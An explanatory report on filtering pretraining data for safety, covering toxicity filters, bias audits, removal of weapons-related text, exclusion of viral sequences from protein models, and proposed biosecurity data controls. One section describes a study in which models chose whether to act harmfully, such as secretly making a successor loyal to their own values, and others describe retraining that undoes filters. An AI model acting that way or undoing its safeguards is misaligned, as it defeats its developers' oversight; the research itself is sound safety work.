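The rewritten versions kept the facts but added context. For example, the caption of an old postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The refusals and moral lessons came from the most harmful pages, so a developer that had deleted those pages would have had no source material for them.

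Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never shown unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but keeping only the safest text also made the corpus less varied, which could account for some of the five-point increase. Both studies used small models. A developer should judge a toxicity filter by testing the finished assistant, because a filter that improves the pretrained model may make the assistant worse.

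### Does filtering work better on knowledge than on behaviour?

These results seem to conflict with the success of filters for scientific subjects. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted efforts to restore the knowledge. They also retested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that filtering did not consistently make those harder to retrain.

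One theory is that filtering suppresses precise knowledge better than general behaviour. A model can learn the steps of a laboratory method only from the few documents that describe them, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what it knows. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from novels, arguments and news reports, and no filter will remove all of those.

Rathi and Radford provide some support. Replacing medical tokens made it easier to train their models to refuse medical questions, whereas filtering toxic text had made models harder to correct. Medicine was also common in their corpus, which helps rule out the simpler explanation that filtering works only on rare subjects.

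*Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 study that O'Brien also worked on, is a harder test of the hypothesis. Web text includes many stories about AI systems that deceive or attack people, from science fiction to safety research. The study tested whether training a model on these stories would make it more likely to behave the same way.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One version had almost no text about AI. Two others had the full web text plus about 1% of machine-written documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either badly or well. Each finished model, in the role of an AI assistant, then had to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, it is designing its successor and can secretly make the new model loyal to its own values. The figures show how often the models chose the harmful action before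 any post-training:

| Training data | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The machine-written stories covered only the article-based scenarios, so the textbook column shows whether their effect spread to new situations. The effect of the good examples spread well, but the effect of the bad ones did not.

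Filtering reduced harmful choices by about a third in one set of scenarios and by almost half in the other, so the strict hypothesis that filtering can't change behaviour is wrong. The results are still consistent with a weaker version, because adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Combining the two worked about as well as adding good examples alone, so filtering contributed little once the good examples were included.

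The filtered model's scenario results may also partly reflect ignorance rather than good behavior. On a separate personality test, its answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and it scored worse on traits such as psychopathy. The researchers suggest that it had not learned well how an AI system is supposed to act. Ignorance can't fully explain the scenario results, though, since random answers would have been harmful half the time.

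The advantage of the good examples persisted through post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with extra stories of bad behaviour also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which resembles the result with 4chan posts. A behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training if the model has already learned to recognise it.

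These were short multiple-choice tests on fairly small models, and a model that picks the right option may still act differently when it controls real software. Cost also limited the researchers to one training run per version. Still, adding good examples looks practical. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining achieved most of the benefit, and the versions lost two to four percentage points on general ability tests.

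A filter for AI-related text could therefore be much narrower than the one in the experiment. The good examples often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a broad filter could delete them too. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests filtering only particularly harmful examples and technical details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Such details are the kind of precise knowledge that, according to the hypothesis, filters suppress best.

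### Measuring whether a dataset is representative

To show that a dataset is representative, a developer must first say whom it should represent. The developer can then compare the data with figures on the intended users, such as their languages, ages and regions. In the EU, the legal test for high-risk systems depends on the system's purpose, so a hospital chatbot for Belgium needs a different mix of data from a coding assistant.

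Language shares are the easiest to calculate, but tokens are a poor unit for measuring them. Software often splits a word in a less common language into more tokens than an English word, which makes that language's share look larger than it is. Counting documents or words is usually more accurate. Speakers of each language should also read a sample of the text, because its language label may be wrong.

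The developer should also calculate, for each filter separately, the share of each group's text or images that it keeps. Dividing one group's share by another's gives a ratio that is easy to compare across filters. A ratio of 1 means that the filter keeps the same share from both groups.

| Filter | Group | Kept | Comparison group | Kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 image filters | Captions with "woman" | 86% | Captions with "man" | 94% | 0.91 |
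| C4 word list | Hispanic-aligned English | 68% | White-aligned English | 93.8% | 0.72 |
| C4 word list | African American English | 58% | White-aligned English | 93.8% | 0.62 |

This takes little time. OpenAI counted words in hundreds of millions of captions within minutes. A sample of 500 examples from each group would also be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between "woman" and "man". The developer should sample each group separately, because a random sample of 4,000 documents would contain only about four from a group that wrote one document in a thousand.

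Comparing removal rates between groups is not enough to show whether a filter is fair. If one group's pages contain more spam, a good filter will remove more of them, so people have to read some of the removed text to find out why it was removed. Equal rates can also hide an imbalance that existed before filtering. If women wrote 10% of the articles in a collection, a filter that kept half of the women's articles and half of the men's would still leave women's share at 10%.

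The context in which each group appears needs a separate check. A developer can count how often words for each group appear alongside particular jobs, crimes or insults, which might have revealed the missing female executives in OpenAI's data. It can also train two small models, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data, and test both on text from each group. Comparing a single model's results across dialects would be less informative, because some kinds of writing are harder to predict than others whatever the training data.

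Maini and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a dataset should publish a report card showing how its safety scores are distributed and how often harmful phrases occur in each of 14 categories. The card could also list how much of each group's text each filter removed. Some groups would be hard to include on it, since few web pages state their author's ethnic origin or health, and software that guesses from names or spelling makes mistakes. A developer legally allowed to use such data to look for bias could ask a few hundred volunteers for writing samples and run them through the filter.

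## Removing weapons-related text from language model data

Filters seem to suppress precise knowledge better than general behaviour, so information about weapons is a promising target. But developers first have to decide which documents to remove. This is difficult because most of the science behind biological and chemical weapons also has peaceful uses, and researchers publish it in ordinary journals.

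### Drawing the line

The UK government's 2023 guidance and China's AI Safety Governance Framework ask developers to leave out dangerous material, and the EU's Code of Practice lists data filtering as an example of a safety measure. Developers who follow them still have to work out which documents count as dangerous.

Suppose a corpus contains a school textbook chapter on the immune system, a paper on growing a virus to make a vaccine, and a paper on how mutations help a virus spread. Almost everyone would keep the textbook chapter. Many biosecurity experts would remove the paper on mutations, although public health agencies use such work to watch for new outbreaks. The vaccine paper is harder to classify because laboratories grow viruses in much the same way whatever the purpose. Chemistry has similar overlaps, such as the one between pesticides and nerve agents.

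Removing too much text will make the model worse at medicine, but the model may be able to infer the missing information if the developer removes too little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most detailed public study of this kind of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem of deciding what to filter by using a boundary that other experts had already set. They aimed to remove the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. This is proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close to something dangerous. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology, so the researchers could define the target by example. Using a proxy also let them publish their results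 in detail. But a filter that works on proxy knowledge might work less well on real weapons information, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer who sets the boundary for a real product will usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

### The two-stage filter

The filter consisted of a keyword list and a classifier. To make the list, a language model extracted scientific terms from about 15,000 of the proxy papers and checked that each term was relevant on its own. The researchers dropped any term if proxy papers accounted for less than 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. Software flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. About 92% of pretraining documents and 91% of midtraining documents contained fewer than two, so they stayed in the corpus without further checks.

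The classifier, a small language model, then scored the flagged documents. The researchers trained it on 198,184 examples, about a third of which contained proxy knowledge. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in many other forms. The researchers therefore had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another label about 75,000 web pages.

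Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% of the computing needed to train one model. Generating synthetic examples used about half of this, and a developer has to do it only once, however large the model or corpus. For a model with ten times as many parameters trained on the same text, building and running the filter would take less than 0.1% of the computing needed for training.

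### The models

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Of these, 500 billion were web text for pretraining. The other 50 billion were for midtraining, and included a large share of scientific papers. One model learned from unfiltered data, and the others from data filtered in different ways. The main comparison was between two settings:

- The strong filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged. This came to 8.42% of pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of midtraining documents.
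- The weak filter treated the pretraining data in the same way, but removed a midtraining document only if the classifier also rejected it. This reduced the share of midtraining documents removed to 4.96%.

### Repairing the test

WMDP's biology section has 1,273 questions, and random guessing scores 25%. The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. When they gave three other language models the options without the questions, the models still scored between 50% and 55%. A model could therefore do fairly well on the test while knowing little biology, which would make a filter look less effective than it was.

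The researchers made two stricter versions. For the first, they deleted the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. For the second, they hid the options so that a model could not compare them. Software measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This method does not work for questions with answers such as "all of the above", so the researchers excluded 197 questions and kept 1,076.

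The repairs made a large difference. The model trained with the weak filter scored 57% on the 405 questions that models could answer by shortcut, but only 34% on the rest. Its overall score of 41% on the original test therefore suggests that it kept more proxy knowledge than the 34% does. A developer that reports only the original score may mislead readers about what its model knows.

Another possible problem was that the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the models were unused to multiple-choice questions. The researchers checked this by training two of the models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. The filtered and unfiltered models both improved by about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them probably reflected a real difference in knowledge.

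### What the models knew

The figures below are percentages. The general knowledge test is MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages the MMLU score with scores from three tests of common sense and reading.

| Training data | Proxy test, shortcuts removed | Proxy test, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
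| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier at both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They scored well above 25% when they could see the options, either because they had kept some proxy knowledge or because the repaired questions still contained clues. On that version, the weak filter eliminated half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

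1 − (34.0 − 25) / (43.0 − 25) = 50%

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic achieved a reduction of about 33%, but with different models and questions, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The researchers observed no overall loss of unrelated abilities. The strong filter lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 points, while the weak filter hardly changed it. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. There is no obvious reason why filtering out biology text would improve that skill, so these scores may vary by several points between training runs.

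The study could easily have missed some of the damage to medicine. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their separate test of harmless biology because these subjects overlap too much with the filter's target. A hospital would consider a model's ignorance of virology a serious loss, but in this experiment it was close to the intended result.

### Documents removed by mistake

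The filters removed a lot of harmless text. The researchers read a random sample of the midtraining documents the weak filter had removed and found many biomedical papers, as intended. They also found a news report on oil prices, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The first two mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic, a common cause of false alarms. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless.

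The classifier's scores suggest that the keyword list was even less precise. In another version of the filter, the researchers removed a flagged document only if the classifier scored it above 0.5. This removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the keyword list alone, so the classifier rated nearly nine in ten flagged documents as more likely to be harmless than not.

The researchers say that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, which they accepted because they wanted to miss as little as possible. The University of Oxford was wrong to write in its announcement of the results, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, that the method removed "only the relevant materials".

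In a summary for a general audience, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, because removing almost a tenth of the data did the model so little harm. This is reasonable if standard tests measure that harm well, but few of them would reveal that a model had not been trained on millions of ordinary articles about the pandemic's effects on jobs, schools or sport.

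The errors may be worse outside English. The researchers trained the classifier only on English text, and one of its false alarms was a set of French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. An English keyword list would also miss many dangerous papers in other languages. Developers train large commercial models on dozens of languages, so they would need filters for each.

### Resistance to retraining

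Filtering is most useful for open-weight models if it strongly resists tampering, meaning that it takes a lot of retraining to restore what the filter removed. Researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the most durable earlier safeguards. Developers apply circuit breaking after pretraining, by training the model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal processing. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well.

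The researchers then retrained the models on the papers from which experts had drawn WMDP's test questions. The model with circuit breaking soon did as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models improved too, but were still behind the original unfiltered model after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood.

Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which taught it nothing about weapons. The same training did not improve the filtered models' scores on the proxy test. Filtering therefore has a practical advantage, because many companies retrain open-weight models on their own documents and could accidentally remove a safeguard such as circuit breaking.

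Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said in the University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This is too strong, since the filtered models' scores rose during retraining. O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in their summary. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data, but they hope it will stop people who have only a little.

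Other experiments suggest that filtering is less durable. Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering by training a model on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. However, they measured how well the model predicted medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well theirs answered exam questions. A model may learn a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts. The studies also differed in model size and subject, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the choice of test.

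### What it would cost to undo the filter

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much. Anyone with the equipment and skill to retrain a model for 100 steps could continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They argue that an attacker's main obstacle would be finding suitable data. Creating WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest that a good retraining dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect than harmless proxies.

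Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of O'Brien's retraining runs took about ten hours on a single processor. At $5 an hour, that run would cost about $50, and they concluded that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that this figure assumes the attacker already has the data, and that some attackers may not know how to retrain a language model. The figure also seems slightly too low for a full reversal, because O'Brien's filtered models still did not match the unfiltered one after such a run. But even ten runs would cost only $500, so the cost of computing is unlikely to deter attackers.

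The case for filtering open-weight models therefore depends mostly on how hard the data is to get. The $200,000 figure probably overstates that difficulty, because it includes the cost of writing exam questions, which an attacker would not need. The proxy papers were already public, so experts were needed mainly to select them, and that may become cheaper as language models improve. Data would be a much greater obstacle if the important details were unpublished or scattered across many sources. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects the success of retraining. As a precaution, they released their models and code but not the documents they removed.

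Filtering is therefore likely to hinder an individual with little money or training much more than a well-funded group with its own scientists.

### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. With a language model's help, the researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a proxy paper. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

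Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the prompt supplied the information, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer, and they resisted some hostile prompts better than models with filtering alone. But attacks that combined retraining with information in the prompt defeated every defence tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

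How much this weakness matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could probably find it too, so the model would add little. That is true for someone who can understand the text, but a model could still greatly help a novice by explaining a technical paper or combining several.

The same property could be an advantage for a company that runs a model on its own servers. The company could filter the model's training data and then give approved researchers a version connected to a database of sensitive papers. Other users would get the model without the database.

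### Teaching false facts

The researchers also tried to make the filter more durable by teaching the model false information about the filtered subject. They had a language model write two versions of the proxy papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one so heavily altered that it was partly nonsense. They added these documents to the midtraining data.

This did not help. The false documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but on other tests they raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them. This surprised the researchers, because Anthropic had reported success with a similar method on a smaller scale. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. The language model that produced the documents had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors probably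 did not form a consistent set of false beliefs. Even if a developer solved these problems, it would be deliberately training its model to give wrong answers about disease, which could harm people with legitimate questions.

### What developers disclose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers filtering a promising way to make open-weight models more resistant to harmful tampering, despite its costs and errors. But developers publish very little about whether and how they filter weapons-related text. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that although some developers had mentioned filtering for safety, none had described how they did it, how much data they removed or what effect the filtering had.

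OpenAI has been among the more specific developers about its filtering. In the model card for *gpt-oss*, a family of open-weight models released in August 2025, it says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model whose parameters it had not released. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing the relevant documents, because a fact that appeared in ten papers would still appear in about five. It also removes harmless biology.

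Google is vaguer about Gemma 4, its 2026 family of open-weight models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has only one sentence on pretraining filters, which are meant to keep test questions out of the data and to reduce unsafe output and the repetition of training text. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists filters for child sexual abuse material, for personal and other sensitive data, and for "content quality and safety". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, also lists filters for pornographic and violent content. None of these descriptions mentions chemical or biological weapons. Google may remove weapons-related text as part of its safety filtering, but readers cannot tell from these documents whether it does.

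O'Brien and colleagues also list Meta among the developers that had mentioned filtering harmful content without giving details. Reflection AI, a newer company, gives more detail in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It reports filtering out duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but retraining can usually undo refusals in open-weight models.

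Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. A June 2026 leaderboard that Google DeepMind reproduces ranks seven open-weight models above Gemma 4, all of them Chinese. China's rules give these companies little reason to report on weapons-related text in their training data, because only a non-binding framework recommends excluding it.

Developers have reasons for secrecy besides protecting their keyword lists. O'Brien and colleagues mention competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from revealing anything about their training data. But these reasons hardly apply to the share of documents a filter removed, or to test scores with and without the filter.

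Outsiders can test an open-weight model's knowledge, and the results suggest that some filters leave much of the targeted knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave their repaired multiple-choice test to a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, whose developers had mentioned filtering harmful content. It scored 52%, while their own larger, unfiltered model scored 43%. Gemma 3 had trained on far more text, so its filter may still have removed some proxy knowledge. Only Google could measure how much, by training a comparable model without the filter.

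## Excluding virus data from biological models

Researchers also train models directly on biological sequences, and some have left out viral sequences for the same reason that other developers filter text about weapons. Sequences are easier to filter than text because public databases record which organism each one came from, but those databases also make the excluded data easy to find.

### How a biological model learns

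A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. DNA is written with four letters. Protein and genome models learn from these strings much as language models learn from text. Evo 2, a genome model that the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned by predicting each letter of DNA from the ones before it. The ESM family of protein models learned by filling in hidden letters.

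Training on genetic sequences teaches a model some biology because natural selection affects which sequences survive. A mutation that breaks an essential protein tends to kill the organism, so it rarely appears in the data and the model gives it a low probability. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that, in tests, Evo 2 predicted with over 90% accuracy which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, were harmless and which might cause disease. A model that could do the same for viruses might help a vaccine designer prepare for new variants, but it might also help somebody make a virus more dangerous.

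Most biological models are open-weight. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that they are smaller than the leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. Scientists also want to check and build on each other's work. Evo 2's developers released its parameters, code and training data, and people downloaded the dataset more than 48,000 times in about a year, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

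Refusal training would be of little use for a genome model, because its input is a sequence, with no written request that might reveal the user's purpose. Excluding data is one of the few remaining safeguards, and AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing a model openly.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The developers did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease.

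The exclusion worked as intended in the developers' own tests. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly, and its probabilities did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked. When the developers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were essentially random. They warned that further training might get around the exclusion. Later work showed that retraining can improve some of the abilities the exclusion was meant to limit, though Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

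EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3-open, removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It gave safety as the reason.

Both exclusions appear to have been voluntary. By the usual estimate, training the larger Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models but far below California's threshold. The model probably falls outside the Commission's definition anyway, because it generates DNA, not language. Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, praised the Evo team's caution in The New York Times (2026), "because they don't get any guidance from anywhere".

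### An experiment with protein models

Until October 2026, nobody had measured how well such exclusions resist retraining, or whether the answer depends on a model's size. Maiwald and colleagues, a group that included researchers from AISI, trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They copied the design of ESM-2, a widely used earlier model, and defined six sets of proteins, each contained in the one before:

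| Tier | Proteins in the set | Use in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and close relatives from other organisms | Filtering |
| 1 | All viral proteins | Filtering and testing |
| 2 | Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Filtering and testing |
| 3 | Proteins from viruses that infect humans | Filtering and testing |
| 4 | Proteins from viruses of particular concern | Testing only |
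| 5 | Influenza A proteins | Testing only |

Tier 0 made up 4.8% of the entries in the original dataset and tier 3 only 0.11%. Each filtered model had an unfiltered twin of the same size, trained for the same number of steps. The researchers gave the models three kinds of test:

- Filling in. Software hides some of a protein's amino acids and measures how much probability the model gives to the correct ones.
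- Mutation effects. The model ranks mutations by how damaging they seem, and the researchers compare its ranking with laboratory results.
- Contacts. The researchers use the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds.

Filtering made at least the larger models worse at all three tests on viral proteins. In the filling-in test, the tier 0 filter raised the average error of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.161 on a logarithmic scale, so it typically gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability than the unfiltered model of the same size did (e^−0.161 ≈ 0.85). On other proteins, the difference was below 1% at every model size.

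The losses from filtering grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found with medical text. In the mutation test, a score of 1 means that the model's ranking matches the laboratory's perfectly, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Filtering lowered the score on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, and had no significant effect on smaller models. The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest sizes, they gained 0.196 on viral proteins, while the filtered models gained 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.

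The effect on contact prediction was smaller. Precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion. On other proteins, the largest filtered model did slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart.

### One family of viruses

Most of the loss came from Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV. Among families with enough test sequences to measure, Retroviridae accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss in the filling-in test. In the mutation test, six of the 31 sets of viral measurements came from this family, and their scores fell by an average of 0.342. Together, these falls made up just over half of the total loss. Retroviridae was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the mutation scores had fallen. Scores for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

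The loss was probably larger for Retroviridae because the unfiltered models performed best on that family. Filtering cannot remove an ability that a model would not have gained from the data anyway. The small loss for influenza therefore does not show that a filter would fail on a better model, but it does mean that the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular virus.

The concentration also affects the choice of filter. In a 650-million-parameter model, removing only human-infecting viruses caused over 60% as much capability loss as the broadest filter, while deleting about one forty-second as much data. A developer worried about misuse might still prefer the broadest filter, because it did not measurably harm performance on other organisms and became relatively more effective in larger models. However, it would also remove data on viruses that infect bacteria, which Evo 2's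 developers kept.

### Moderately effective but not durable

When the researchers trained the filtered models further on the removed data, the models regained nearly all their lost performance. For the largest model, matching the unfiltered version on the filling-in test cost between $47 and $79 in computing, and the mutation test cost less. Pretraining that model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 3 billion parameters × 315 billion tokens), so undoing the filter took less than half a percent of the original computing.

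Maiwald and colleagues call the filter moderately effective because it reduced performance on viral proteins and almost nothing else, but only partially and unevenly. They do not consider it durable, because a person with modest resources and the right data can reverse it. The cost of reversing it rose with model size, and they suggest it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But even a thousandfold increase would raise it to only about $80,000, which a well-funded group could pay.

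The experiment may understate what filtering can do. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins to begin with, and the researchers trained their models for fewer steps than the original, stopping while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences could be due to chance. None of the tests measured whether a model could help somebody cause harm, and there is no accepted way yet to convert these scores into a level of risk.

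### An easier boundary, but public data

A developer filtering protein data can mostly rely on the species label instead of a classifier. Maiwald and colleagues made some corrections by hand, but they did not have to choose a classification threshold, and the rarity of the targets did not cause many false alarms, as it can when filtering text.

However, the label identifies the organism without showing how dangerous it is, so someone still has to decide which viruses to exclude. Most viruses are harmless to people, and researchers need data on the harmful ones to develop vaccines and treatments.

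The larger difference is that the missing data is easier to get for proteins than for text. A good text dataset for retraining takes effort to collect, but most of the relevant protein data is already in public databases, sorted by organism. The $80 estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing this data, an omission the researchers consider reasonable for protein models.

Filtering out some virus families had little effect on the models' performance on other families, which suggests that a model needs data from a family to become good at predicting its proteins. If so, restricting access to the data could work where filtering alone does not.

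### Biosecurity data levels

More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes such controls. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five biosecurity data levels. The researchers at the conference did not endorse these levels.

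| Level | Type of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must also prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Users must also get approval for each use |
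| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits of this kind, from families that could cause human pandemics | Users must also pass screening in advance |

For the top two levels, the data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved scientists run their own software. Staff check the results before anything leaves. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way with health records, though not for training large AI models. The system would also stop users from exporting the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

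Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. They want scientists to be able to apply the rules without much guesswork, and they want deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, could write a first version if Congress were slow to act.

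The rules would apply only to newly created data, so they would not have stopped the retraining in the October experiment, which used sequences that were already public. They would mainly help by restricting access to future laboratory measurements of what particular mutations do, which are expensive to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs such measurements because sequences alone contain too little information about how a virus behaves. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach became good enough.

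Yassif says the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, also supports managed access to high-risk data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the models themselves. The two ideas complement each other, since restricted data is less useful to someone who cannot get a capable model to train on it.

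### Objections from open science

The strongest practical worry is that restricting virus data could hinder the response to outbreaks. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, and reports that experts warn restrictions could impede science and international cooperation. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), raises the same concern, though its author admires the proposal.

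Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That exception would have freed data on the new coronavirus once officials recognised the outbreak, but it may not have freed data on related coronaviruses, which vaccine developers also needed. Access could also be slow, because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request.

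Some experts doubt that withholding pathogen data would greatly limit dangerous abilities, because biological design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The October experiment is some evidence against this view, since its models learned little about one family of viruses from the others. But it tested only one type of model, and two of the researchers, Maiwald and Crook, also helped write the proposal for data levels.

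Data controls would also need wide international support. If one country restricted a dataset and another published something equivalent, scientists in the first country would bear the burden with little gain in safety.

No government appears to have adopted the levels. Existing US guidance favours open access to data from federally funded research, but the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that it allows sensitive data to be protected, so controls might not require a complete change of policy. The New York Times reports that the NIH introduced a policy against high-risk experiments in the summer of 2026, but that policy covers laboratory work, not access to data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report on US biosecurity by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, treats data governance as part of prevention, alongside controls on AI models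 and on the companies that make synthetic DNA. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal for the levels, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers who exclude viral data currently have to guess which data is risky.

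## The dispute over filtering the most capable models

Anthropic has tested filtering on its own models and decided not to rely on it against chemical and biological weapons. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, wants better evidence before other developers make the same decision. The two sides disagree partly because they have different models in mind. A company that runs a model on its own servers has defences that the developer of an open-weight model lacks.

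### Anthropic's reasons

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained the decision in a post on X in early 2026. He conceded that filtering has one great advantage, because nobody can extract dangerous knowledge from a model that lacks it, whether by tricking the model or stealing its parameters.

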